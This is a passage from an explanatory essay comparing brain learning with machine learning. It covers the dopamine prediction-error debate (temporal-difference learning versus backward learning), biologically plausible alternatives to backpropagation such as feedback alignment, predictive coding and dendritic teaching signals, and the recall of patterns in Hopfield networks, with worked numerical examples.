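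The match between the algorithm and the dopamine signal is better evidence of convergence than the resemblance between convolutional networks and the visual cortex, because the algorithm was developed before the signal was discovered and so could not have been modelled on it. The two discoveries were not wholly independent, though, since Sutton and Barto tested their models on conditioning and Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in animals undergoing conditioning.

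Engineers had their own reasons to keep using temporal-difference learning. In the 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon used it to reach human-level backgammon. DeepMind's 2015 Atari player combined it with a deep network and experience replay, in which the program stores past moments and trains on them again.

### Many predictions instead of one

Standard temporal-difference learning predicts the average reward. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind had their game-playing programs learn the probability of each possible reward instead. This approach, called distributional reinforcement learning, can double performance or more.

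One version makes a small change to the standard algorithm by weighting positive and negative errors differently. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10, equally often. A standard learner settles on a prediction of 5, where upward and downward corrections balance. An optimistic learner, which triples its positive errors, settles at 7.5, where the corrections are 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 and −7.5. A pessimistic learner, which triples its negative errors, settles at 2.5. If all three then receive a reward of 5, the standard learner has no error, the optimistic one has an error of −2.5 and the pessimistic one has an error of +2.5. Together, the predictions of many learners with different weightings describe the shape of the reward distribution.

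Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested whether dopamine neurons differ in this way. They analysed recordings from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, in which mice received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. A neuron's reversal point is the amount at which it switches from firing below its baseline to firing above it. The reversal points varied widely, although the standard theory predicts that they would be about the same for all the neurons. When the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 significantly below it.

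The team had to rule out noise and variation between mice as explanations for the differences among neurons. Reversal points estimated from half of the trials correlated at 0.58 with those estimated from the other half, which would not happen if the differences were only noise. The differences also appeared within a single animal, as six of the 16 neurons in the mouse with the most recorded neurons fired above baseline in response to a 5-microlitre reward and five fired below it.

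Neurons vary for many reasons, so a more demanding test checked whether two of their properties were linked. Neurons that respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones should have higher reversal points, and they did. The team also reconstructed the approximate distribution of reward sizes from the neurons' firing. These results favour a range of predictions over a single average, but they don't show that a mouse uses the whole distribution when it chooses, or where the asymmetry comes from. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* derives the asymmetry from normalisation, a common neural process that scales each response relative to a background level. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later reported a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate cortex.

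Dabney and Kurth-Nelson wrote that the finding "validates distributional reinforcement learning" for AI. It may have reassured engineers, but the Atari scores had already shown that the algorithm worked, and the mouse data did not suggest a better one. Neuroscience gained more, because the finding offered an explanation for differences between neurons and a new source of hypotheses about illness. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) bases a theory of depression on distributional coding.

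AI researchers have also borrowed vocabulary from neuroscience. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "dopamine neurons" for units in a language model whose activity tracks temporal-difference errors. To estimate the value at each paragraph break in an answer, the researchers had the model finish the answer from that point many times and averaged the rewards. They then trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's internal activity, to predict how much the value had changed since the previous break. A probe can find such a signal but can't show that the model learns from it, the way animals seem to learn from dopamine.

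### Many time horizons

Standard temporal-difference learning also uses a single discount factor, so its value estimates don't separate a reward's size from its delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 0.9 one step away and a reward of 1 two steps away both have a value of 0.81. A second learner with a factor of 0.5 would distinguish them, valuing the first at 0.45 and the second at 0.25.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, showed that artificial agents with several discount factors did better than agents with one at tasks such as reporting when a reward would come, regardless of its size. They then examined 50 dopamine neurons in eight mice. Each of four odours signalled a different delay before the mice received water, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. As the delay grew, the response to the odour fell steeply in some neurons and slowly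 in others, which indicates that the neurons had different discount factors. The team could decode when the mice expected water from the activity of the whole population, and the decoding was better than with a model that gave every neuron the same discount factor. A neuron's discount factor in this task also correlated with its discount factor in a second task, which suggests that it reflects a lasting property of the cell rather than noise.

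AlphaGalileo's press release *An algorithm reveals how our brain is motivated* credits Alexandre Pouget, one of the team, with a purely mathematical algorithm that the Harvard researchers' data then matched. The idea appeared earlier in neuroscience. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) modelled an animal as many small learners, each with its own discount factor. Together these learners reproduce the way people and animals discount delayed rewards, steeply at first and then more gently. Kurth-Nelson later worked on the distributional study at DeepMind, and so carried ideas between the fields as much as any paper did.

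Time horizons also differ across the striatum, a large structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that in rats the horizons shorten from the lower part of the striatum to its upper outer part.

### Learning backwards from rewards

Some dopamine signals do not fit the theory easily. Kutlu and colleagues (2022) found that new, neutral stimuli trigger dopamine release in mice although they predict no reward, and that changing this release altered how well the mice later learned about the stimuli. Dopamine can also ramp up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, saw such ramps only when the gaps between trials were short compared with the trials.

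Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) made a broader challenge in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They proposed that when a reward arrives, an animal searches its memory for what came before, rather than mainly learning what follows a cue. Suppose a cue sounds 100 times and 10 rewards arrive, each after a cue. The forward probability, that a reward follows the cue, is 10%. The backward probability, that a cue came before the reward, is 100%. The animal can use Bayes' rule to get the forward probability from the backward one, multiplying by the number of rewards and dividing by the number of cues (100% × 10/100 = 10%). In their model, called ANCCR, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

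The two theories predict the same results for most classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests where the predictions differ. They measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where support for the prediction-error theory was strongest.

| What the mice experienced | Prediction-error theory | ANCCR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their first drops of sucrose, at random times | Response to sucrose shrinks slightly with experience | Response grows | It grew in every mouse |
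| A longer gap than usual before a random drop | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger response |
| A delay between cue and reward that went from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue falls | Little or no change | No significant change |
| A second cue while the reward for the first was still due | Dip | Weaker but positive response | Weaker but positive response |
| Two cues in sequence, with dopamine suppressed from the second cue until the reward | No learning | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

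The sucrose result is hard to explain with the theory, because a prediction error can't be larger than the error for a completely unexpected reward, and the first drops were the least expected. The mice also licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need time to learn that they liked sugar. The team also looked for an error that moves gradually back from the reward to the cue, as in the worked example, and did not find it, although Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues had reported such a shift earlier that year.

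These tests could rule out particular versions of temporal-difference learning, but not the whole family. Every version needs a list of states, the situations to which the learner assigns values, and Jeong and colleagues used conventional lists. They conceded that another list might fit their data, but objected that the theory can't be refuted if any list is allowed.

### The replies

Much of the reply has come from Uchida's laboratory, which also took part in the distributional and multi-timescale studies. Most of the evidence for backward learning comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco, where Jeong and colleagues worked.

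*Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a commentary in The Transmitter from Uchida's side, cites a 2020 virtual reality experiment. A mouse's dopamine rose briefly when the experimenters teleported it closer to a reward and fell briefly when they teleported it further away. The experiment could distinguish a signal for value, which would stay high after a jump towards the reward, from a signal for change in value, which should return to its earlier level. According to the commentary, ANCCR does not produce these brief changes, although Jeong and colleagues had claimed that it did. Nor does ANCCR easily explain why firing dips more when a mouse misses a reward it had a 90% chance of getting than when it misses one it had a 10% chance of getting.

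Qian and colleagues taught mice that one odour, A, meant a 75% chance of water. Odour A began 40% of trials, an odour that meant no water began 20%, and the other 40% were blank. In one group, the blank trials then began to deliver water 75% of the time. A second group received the same extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it. Licking after odour A fell in the first group and held steady in the second. The dopamine response to odour A fell in both, but much less in the second. In both groups, 30% of trials (0.4 × 0.75) delivered water after odour A and another 30% delivered the extra water, so the share of rewards that followed odour A can't explain the difference.

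The error formula can explain this result if the time between trials has its own value. Ignoring discounting, suppose odour A is worth 0.7 and the time before it is worth 0.1. The odour then produces an error of 0.6. If free water raises the value of the time before the odour to 0.3, the error falls to 0.4. Water that always follows odour C raises the value of that time less.

This explanation depends on the choice of states, which is what Jeong and colleagues objected to. A common version of the model, with no states between trials, predicted no change in either group. A version that timed the gaps perfectly predicted a similar fall in both. The version that fitted the data had two states between trials and assumed that the mouse was never certain which one it was in. However, Qian and colleagues also trained recurrent networks using only the odours, the rewards and the temporal-difference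 error. The networks developed similar states without anyone choosing them, which partly answers the objection.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a preprint from October 2025, adds anatomical evidence by describing a loop between dopamine neurons and a type of striatal neuron in mice. When the striatal neurons were stimulated steadily, dopamine activity settled below its baseline, and faster stimulation made it settle lower. The formula predicts this because a constant value V gives an error of γV − V. With a discount factor of 0.9, a value of 1 gives −0.1 and a value of 2 gives −0.2. A signal that tracked only change would return to baseline. The experiment shows that the circuit can do the subtraction, but not that the subtraction accounts for everything an animal learns from rewards.

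### New evidence for backward learning

In February 2026, Burke, Taylor and colleagues reported in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. Mice that waited a minute between trials needed about 94 pairings of tone and sucrose before they licked at the tone, while mice that waited ten minutes needed about nine, so both groups took roughly an hour and a half to learn. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after 3.6 trials with the longer wait, compared with 36 with the shorter one.

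In standard temporal-difference models, the modeller picks the learning rate. Setting it ten times higher for the second group could fit this result, but nothing in the theory explains why it should be ten. Burke and colleagues show that the proportion follows from a model of backward learning. For now, I count this as an advantage for the backward account, though modellers might add a rule to the older theory that ties the learning rate to the spacing of rewards.

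The sharpest test so far concerns forgetting. When a cue stops bringing rewards, animals stop responding to it, but they relearn quickly once the rewards return, so some memory must survive. If animals store backward associations, from rewards to the cues that preceded them, and update them only when a reward arrives, then only rewards that come without the cue can erase the memory. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mice that had learned that tones A and B each brought sucrose half the time. One group then heard tone A repeatedly without sucrose, and later relearned it within a few trials. A second group heard unrewarded tone A mixed with rewarded trials of tone B. These mice relearned tone A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. When the researchers suppressed dopamine during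 the rewards for tone B, the memory of tone A survived.

Some prediction-error models could still explain the first two groups' results by assuming that animals infer a hidden change of situation and store what they learn in each situation separately. The team tested this with a third group of mice, which heard only unrewarded tone A for five days, as the first group had, and then only tone B with its usual rewards. If the mice had stored their memory of tone A under an earlier situation, it should have been protected by then, but they relearned tone A slowly. A recurrent network of the kind that Qian and colleagues used also failed to reproduce the difference between the first two groups. Slow relearning is indirect evidence that a memory has been lost, but no version of the older theory that the team tested predicted the whole pattern.

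Both laboratories usually judge what a mouse has learned by counting its licks. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that dopamine also drives licking directly. If they are right, an experimenter who changes dopamine and counts licks at the same time can't be sure whether the change affected the mouse's learning or only its urge to lick.

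## Backpropagation and how the brain learns

A burst of dopamine reaches large groups of neurons at once. It can signal that an outcome was better than expected, but not which connections between neurons helped produce it. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning from such chemicals works but is inefficient, because "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal".

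The credit assignment problem is working out which connections to change, and how. Machine learning solves it very effectively with backpropagation, which owes little to biology. Since the 1980s, neuroscientists have been asking whether the brain does something similar.

### Backpropagation on two weights

Suppose an input of 2 passes through a weight of 0.4 to a hidden unit, whose output passes through a weight of 0.5 to an output unit. If we leave out the nonlinearity for simplicity, the hidden unit's value is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the output is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the correct answer is 1, the error is 0.6.

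The later weight can follow the rule for a single layer, which multiplies the learning rate, the error and the input to that weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, it rises by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.048, to 0.548. The earlier weight can't use the rule yet, because the training example gives no correct value for the hidden unit. Backpropagation sends the error back through the later weight, which gives the hidden unit a share of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The earlier weight then rises by 0.1 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.06, to 0.46. The same input now produces 2 × 0.46 × 0.548 ≈ 0.50.

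The factor of 0.5 measures how strongly the hidden unit affects the output. If the later weight had been −0.5, raising the hidden unit's value would have lowered the output, so the earlier weight should have moved the other way. Choosing the right change for the earlier weight therefore requires knowing the later one.

In a real network each hidden unit feeds many others. To find its share of the error, backpropagation multiplies each of their errors by the connecting weight, adds the results, and multiplies the total by the slope of the unit's own nonlinearity. If a unit feeds one unit with an error of 0.6 through a weight of 0.5, and another with an error of 0.2 through a weight of −0.3, the total is 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24. The calculation moves back layer by layer until every weight has its correction. Changing each weight slightly and running the network again would give the same corrections,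 but a billion weights would need a billion runs, while backpropagation needs one run forwards and one backwards.

Backpropagation did not come from brain research. Seppo Linnainmaa described the method in 1970 while studying how rounding errors build up in computer calculations. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986 by using it to train networks with hidden units.

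### Why biologists objected

In 1989 Francis Crick, who had turned to neuroscience after his work on DNA, published an article sceptical that brains learn by backpropagation. Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, count him among the early critics who noticed that backpropagation is not local, meaning that each synapse would need information from distant places and other times.

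The best-known difficulty is that the error has to return through copies of the forward weights. The chain used the weight of 0.5 twice, once to carry the signal forwards and once to carry the error back. A computer can read the same number again, but an axon normally carries spikes in one direction. A brain would therefore need a separate return connection of the same strength, and the two would have to stay equal while learning changed them.

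Timing is also a problem. A computer stores every unit's activity during the forward pass, then runs the errors backwards and finally changes the weights. A brain keeps receiving new input, so by the time an error reached an early area, the activity that caused it might be gone.

Errors can also be negative, but a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes per second, and it can't easily switch between sending positive and negative signals. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) describes Dale's principle, the division of real neurons into excitatory and inhibitory cells, which artificial networks typically ignore.

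These objections apply to a literal copy of the algorithm. Theorists have since looked for mechanisms that would give each synapse roughly the same correction as backpropagation, using only signals available nearby.

### Doing without exact copies

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward weights don't have to match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights.

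If the chain's backward weight is fixed at −0.3 instead of matching the forward weight of 0.5, the hidden unit at first receives an error of the wrong sign. The earlier weight falls, and the output gets worse, dropping from 0.4 to about −0.4. But once the earlier weight is negative, the hidden unit's value is also negative, and the single-layer rule pushes the later weight below zero, giving it the same sign as the backward weight. If the steps are small, the weights end near −0.89 and −0.56, and the output is 2 × (−0.89) × (−0.56) ≈ 1.

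Feedback alignment worked well on small tasks but badly on large ones. In tests by Bartunov and colleagues, cited in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), it reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on the ImageNet photographs. Target propagation, which failed on the same task, sends back desired activities instead of errors. Each layer learns to estimate what activity in the layer below would have produced a given result. In the chain, an output of 1 would have required a hidden value of 2, so 2 becomes the hidden unit's target.

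Later methods let the backward weights learn as well. Suppose a forward weight of 0.5 and a backward weight of −0.3 always receive the same change, and both also lose a tenth of their value at every step. The shared changes don't affect the gap between them, which shrinks from 0.8 to 0.72, then 0.65, and eventually almost to nothing. Neither weight's update requires the other's value. This method, known as Kolen-Pollack learning, had a top-choice error of 23.9% on ImageNet with a 50-layer network, compared with 23.4% for a related method called weight mirrors and 22.9% for backpropagation. Etter describes a cruder version in which the backward weights share only the signs of the forward ones, and its performance on ImageNet also approaches that of backpropagation in some cases.

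*Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (University of Bern, September 2026) describes a rule for spiking neurons that may get the same result from noise. Under this rule, random fluctuations in activity can reveal a mismatch between two connections, so distant synapses can align without communicating. The need for copied weights is therefore a weaker objection to the idea that the brain uses backpropagation than it was in 1989, although experimenters have yet to find such a mechanism in a brain.

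These methods also need the error to arrive in time. In *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?*, Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio (2025) simulated networks in which activity and weights change continuously, with no separate phases. Learning depended on how long the input and its error overlapped. If an input lasts 100 milliseconds and its error arrives 40 milliseconds late, about 60% of the useful change remains, and with a delay of 100 milliseconds none does. When the error had to travel back one layer at a time, the delays added up and learning needed longer inputs. The simulations covered only small tasks, such as recognising digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

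### Settling before learning

Predictive coding began as a theory of the visual cortex, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999. In the version that theorists now use for learning, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and separate error signals measure the mismatches. Fayyazi, Daruwalla and Javadzadeh (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics*, write the quantity that the network reduces as

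energy = ½ × the sum of (activity − predicted activity)² over all units

To train the chain, an experimenter holds the input at 2 and the output at the correct answer, 1, and lets the hidden unit settle at the value that minimizes the energy, which is 1.04. The earlier weight predicted 0.8, so the hidden unit's error is 0.24. The later weight now predicts 1.04 × 0.5 = 0.52, so the output's error is 0.48. Backpropagation gave errors of 0.3 and 0.6, which are in the same ratio. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error on one side of it and the activity on the other, both of which are available at the synapse.

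The match gets closer if the network nudges the output only slightly towards the right answer. With a nudge a hundredth as strong as the network's own predictions, the errors settle at about 0.006 and 0.003, and dividing them by 0.01 gives almost exactly 0.6 and 0.3. This is the idea behind equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published in 2017. Predictive coding does not remove every objection, because in the standard equations the hidden unit still receives the output's error through a copy of the forward weight.

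Some theorists think the settling itself is an advantage. In 2024 Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues called the principle prospective configuration, in which the network first finds the activity it should have after learning and then changes its weights to make that activity permanent. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day an injured ear prevents it from hearing the water, but it can still smell the salmon.

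Suppose the sight of the river has a value of 1 and drives one hidden unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and every weight is 1. The sound turns out to be 0 and the smell 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden unit and the weight to the sound, both to 0.8. The bear's expected sound falls to 0.64, but its expected smell also falls, to 0.8, although the smell never changed. If the activity settles before the weights change, the hidden unit drops to 0.67 and the weight to the smell rises to compensate. The expected sound then falls to 0.85 and the expected smell only to 0.97. For the same drop in the expected sound, backpropagation lowers the expected smell about three times as much. Song and colleagues reported that learning after the activity settles did better than backpropagation in conditions that animals commonly face, and matched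 results from experiments on people and rats.

The two routes can be hard to tell apart. Fayyazi and colleagues compared predictive coding with deep feedback control, a theory in which a central controller sends the output's error directly to every layer. Once a predictive coding network has settled, each layer's error is equivalent to one sent from the output, and in a linear network with one hidden layer the two theories are identical. Finding error signals in an early brain area therefore wouldn't by itself show whether they had come down through each layer or directly from the top.

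### Errors in dendrites, or in time

Another proposal relies on the shape of the neuron. A pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, has dendrites (the branches that receive signals) near its body and more at the end of a long trunk that reaches towards the surface of the brain. Signals from the senses arrive mostly near the body, and feedback from higher areas arrives mostly on the far branches. The neuron could therefore receive its input and its teaching signal in different places at the same time, without separate phases.

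von Hünerbein and colleagues review models that work this way. In a 2014 model by Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn, a dendrite learns to predict how much the cell body will fire, while a teaching signal pushes the body up or down. If the dendrite predicts a rate of 0.8 and the teaching signal lifts the body to 1.0, the synapses on the dendrite strengthen in proportion to the difference, 0.2, times their own input. If the teaching signal lowers the body to 0.6, they weaken. The difference can be negative although both firing rates are positive, which answers the objection about signs. von Hünerbein and colleagues go further and call dendritic compartments necessary for powerful, fully local learning without phases.

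In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) proposes that neurons represent error as a change in their activity over time. In this theory, a group of neurons in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, first carries the cortex's prediction and then, about a tenth of a second later, the actual outcome. The difference spreads through the cortex's two-way connections, and each synapse strengthens if activity rises from prediction to outcome and weakens if it falls. The theory needs no dedicated error neurons, which O'Reilly considers a strength because he finds no significant evidence that the cortex separates error neurons from other neurons as sharply as predictive coding requires.

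O'Reilly cites a test by Jang and colleagues, who stimulated pairs of connected neurons in a laboratory preparation for 200 milliseconds at a time. The synapse strengthened when the rate rose from 25 to 50 spikes per second halfway through, and weakened when it fell from 50 to 25. Steady firing at either rate caused no lasting change. Steady firing at 50 involved the most activity, so a simple Hebbian rule would have predicted strengthening there. The result fits O'Reilly's rule well for a single synapse, but it doesn't test whether changes in activity carry useful errors across a whole cortex. He describes his claim that no other theory meets all his criteria as "deliberately provocative".

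### Opposite signals to neighbouring neurons

Most of these theories imply that each neuron receives its own teaching signal. Such a signal is hard to identify because experimenters need to know whether the neuron should fire more or less, and in ordinary behaviour nobody knows what a single neuron contributes. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) therefore assigned the neurons' contributions themselves in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. The version cited here is a preprint from Harnett's laboratory, and Nature published the work in February 2026.

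The team fixed each mouse's head under a microscope and chose eight or ten pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. They randomly split these neurons into two intermingled groups of four or five. Activity in one group, called P+, turned a striped pattern on a screen towards the horizontal, while activity in the other, P−, turned it back towards the vertical. A mouse that got the pattern to the horizontal within 28 seconds received sugar water. The team set the threshold for reward so that the mouse's existing activity would have succeeded about half the time.

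Over 14 days, six mice learned to reach the target more often and more quickly, mainly by reducing the activity of the P− neurons while the P+ neurons stayed about as active. The two groups had been equally active on the first day and were intermingled in the same tissue, so a general rise in alertness could not explain the improvement.

The researchers used a protein that glows when a neuron is active, and watched each cell at two points, one near the body and one further up the trunk, close to the far branches. The two points nearly always lit up together, but their relative brightness varied. For each neuron, the team fitted a line that predicted the trunk signal from the signal near the body. If the line predicted 10 and the trunk showed 13, the dendritic signal had been amplified by 3. If the trunk showed 8, the signal had been damped by 2. This difference is the part of the dendrite's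 activity that the body's activity doesn't account for.

The remainders contained some signal. In about a fifth of 466 neurons, the activity of surrounding cells in the previous two seconds predicted whether a dendrite would be amplified or damped with 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The remainders of the whole population also indicated whether a trial was about to succeed, with 57% accuracy, and whether it had just succeeded, with 63%. These accuracies are modest but above chance.

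The main test compared the two groups, which a broadcast signal would have affected in the same way. Instead, while the pattern was turning towards the target, dendritic signals were relatively amplified in P+ neurons and relatively damped in P− neurons. This reversed while the pattern was turning away. The team saw this in all six mice, and it held when they looked only at neurons whose bodies were equally active in both situations. The signs of the signals also predicted how each neuron's activity changed during learning.

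To test whether the signals mattered, the team used light in a second set of mice to activate inhibitory cells in the outermost layer of the cortex, which damp the far dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice learned poorly. The light also made the neurons less active overall, so the team set the task's threshold from activity recorded under the light. Even so, the light may have disturbed other processing in the same tissue.

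### Are the signals gradients?

The experiment is strong evidence that neurons in the cortex receive individual teaching signals, matched to what each one contributes, and that learning this task depends on dendrites. Individual signals are much closer to backpropagation than a single dopamine signal is. But in backpropagation each signal is a gradient, a specific number passed down through the layers, and the evidence that the brain uses such signals is much weaker.

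The dendrites tracked changes in the error rather than the error itself. If an error stays at 0.6, backpropagation keeps sending corrections, but a signal that tracks change would stop. Francioni and colleagues point out that their data might also fit a form of target propagation. They don't know the source of the signals, which could be higher brain areas, local circuits, or chemicals such as dopamine. The signals might also help control the neurons from moment to moment instead of changing synapses.

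The design also avoided the hardest part of credit assignment. The chosen neurons drove the screen directly, so they corresponded to the later weight in the chain. The mouse still had to discover which way each group turned the pattern, but the experiment didn't test whether a neuron further back receives a correction that accounts for the connections ahead of it. Neurons outside both groups whose activity correlated with P+ or P− did show the same pattern of signals. They may have helped drive the controlled neurons, or the signals may reach any cell that tends to fire with the controlled neurons.

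Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, found a similar separation in a more natural task. They trained mice to lick one of two spouts after a sound, then moved both spouts to the right, so that licks aimed at the right spout's old position often hit the left one. In the frontal cortex, cell bodies followed both the cue and the movement, while the far dendrites mostly followed the cue. After the move, the dendrites also showed extra activity on mistakes that the mouse went on to correct. Dendrites therefore do carry information of their own, but here it was tied to corrective action rather than to error alone.

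In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of backpropagation in the human brain. They showed a network the same photographs that volunteers had seen in brain scanners, calculated the network's backpropagated gradients, and fitted a linear map to predict brain activity from them. The gradients predicted activity in the higher visual areas, including some that the network's ordinary activity could not predict. If the brain ran backpropagation, the gradients of the deepest layers should appear first, in the highest areas, and those of earlier layers should follow in lower areas. But the gradients of all layers matched brain activity best at the same moment, and those of the deep layers tended to match early visual areas.

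This counts against a literal backward sweep, though not conclusively. Gradients depend on what a network is trained to do, and the main network here learned from unlabeled images, with an objective the brain may not share. The volunteers were also only looking at pictures and remembering them, so there may have been little learning for the study to detect.

Comparing trained networks with the brain doesn't settle how the brain learns either. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) reports that training with labels made networks less like the early visual cortex, and that backpropagation reduced the similarity more than local rules such as predictive coding did. But *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found that an untrained network could match V1 better than one trained with backpropagation, so the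 local rules may have preserved more of the similarity simply because they changed the networks less.

In October 2026 Tomaso Poggio, Harnett and colleagues argued that a plausible account of learning must also explain how the machinery that delivers the corrections gets built, since a brain has no engineer to wire it (Michalowski, 2026, *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*). Most theories of credit assignment take this feedback pathway as given. Poggio's group showed that randomly connected units with simple rules for changing their connections can organise themselves into a network that learns.

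### Can any of these rules replace backpropagation?

Some alternatives to backpropagation now come close to it on ImageNet. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (June 2026), Kerjan, Høier and Scellier trained a ten-layer predictive coding network on full-size photographs. Its five guesses missed the right category on 13.23% of them, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained with backpropagation. A year earlier, *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) had presented a network with 15 hidden layers on Tiny ImageNet, a much smaller benchmark, as an advance. The 2026 result beats AlexNet's from 2012, but engineers passed that level long ago.

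The best version nudged the output both towards and away from the right answer and compared the two settled states, because this gives a better approximation of the gradient that backpropagation calculates exactly. Holding the output at the right answer, as predictive coding traditionally does, worked about as well on an easier set of images but clearly worse on a shrunken version of ImageNet. The simulation also sent errors back through the forward weights, so it doesn't remove the objection that the brain would need a copy of those weights.

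Al Mubasher and Awad found that the brain-inspired methods that work at the largest scale, such as Kolen-Pollack learning, stay closest to backpropagation. Rules that use only mechanisms real synapses are known to have are much further behind. A spiking network with 6,400 excitatory neurons, trained only by a rule based on the relative timing of spikes, reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, a task that ordinary networks had nearly solved years earlier. A newer rule modelled on dendrites trains several kinds of network, including transformers, competitively on small image sets, but not yet on the full ImageNet. Al Mubasher and Awad concluded in August 2026 that no alternative matches backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and fit with existing hardware.

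Hardware explains part of the gap. Graphics chips are good at the large, regular multiplications that backpropagation uses and poor at the scattered local updates that brains seem to use. But hardware can't explain why local rules score lower on the same images, and theorists are now asking why they do. Forward-Forward, a rule from Geoffrey Hinton, gives each layer its own goal and sends no errors back. *The Price of Locality* (2026) examines why it does worse than backpropagation.

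Language models are a harder test of alternatives to backpropagation. *SOLO* (2026) applies local learning to the pretraining of models with billions of weights, and *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026) develops a relative of feedback alignment that sends the output error directly to each layer. Such methods also appeal to engineers because, under backpropagation, early layers can't change until the error has passed back through all the later ones. But O'Reilly, who believes that the brain approximates backpropagation, notes that essentially every powerful network is still trained with backpropagation itself.

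The main practical argument for brain-like learning rules is now that they could use less energy. Kerjan and colleagues work on equilibrium propagation because a physical device that settles into equilibrium by itself could, in principle, learn without a digital computer to calculate the gradients. They ran their ImageNet experiment on ordinary graphics chips, and they say it is still unclear whether such a device could run their predictive coding network efficiently.

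## Associative memory, replay and the problem of forgetting

Equilibrium propagation depends on a network that settles into a stable state. In 1982 John Hopfield, a physicist who had turned to biology, used such a network as a model of memory. People can often recall a whole song from its first few notes. Computer scientists call this kind of memory content-addressable, because part of the content is enough to find the rest. Ordinary computer memory instead finds information by the address where it is stored.

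### Recalling a pattern by hand

In a Hopfield network every unit connects to every other unit, and each connection has the same weight in both directions. In the usual version, a unit's value is either +1 or −1. To store a pattern, a modeller uses a form of Hebbian learning, setting the weight between each pair of units to the product of their values, which is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. To recall the pattern, the modeller starts the network in a damaged version of it and updates the units one at a time. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.

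Hopfield showed that one quantity, which he called energy, can never rise during recall:

E = −½ × the sum of wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all units i and j

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the values of two units and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. Since the energy can't rise and the network has a finite number of states, the network eventually stops changing.

Suppose a network of four units stores the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). The weight is +1 between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, and −1 between the other four pairs. Each of the six pairs contributes −1 to the energy, so the stored pattern has an energy of −6. If the network starts with the second unit wrong, at (+1, −1, −1, −1), three pairs contribute +1 and the energy is 0. The second unit receives 1 × 1 from the first, (−1) × (−1) from the third and (−1) × (−1) from the fourth. The total is 3, so the unit switches to +1 and the energy falls back to −6.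 The other units already match the signs of their inputs, so recall is complete. The mirror image (−1, −1, +1, +1) also has an energy of −6, and a network that starts with three of its four units wrong will recall the mirror image instead.

To store several patterns, the modeller adds up the weights that each pattern would need alone, so the patterns interfere with one another. Suppose a network of 100 units stores 14 random patterns and is currently in one of them. That pattern pushes each unit towards its correct value with a strength of 99, while the other 13 add a random push, typically of about 36. Only about three units in a thousand get a total with the wrong sign. With 30 patterns, the random push is typically about 54, and about three units in a hundred get the wrong sign, which then pushes other units towards the wrong values.

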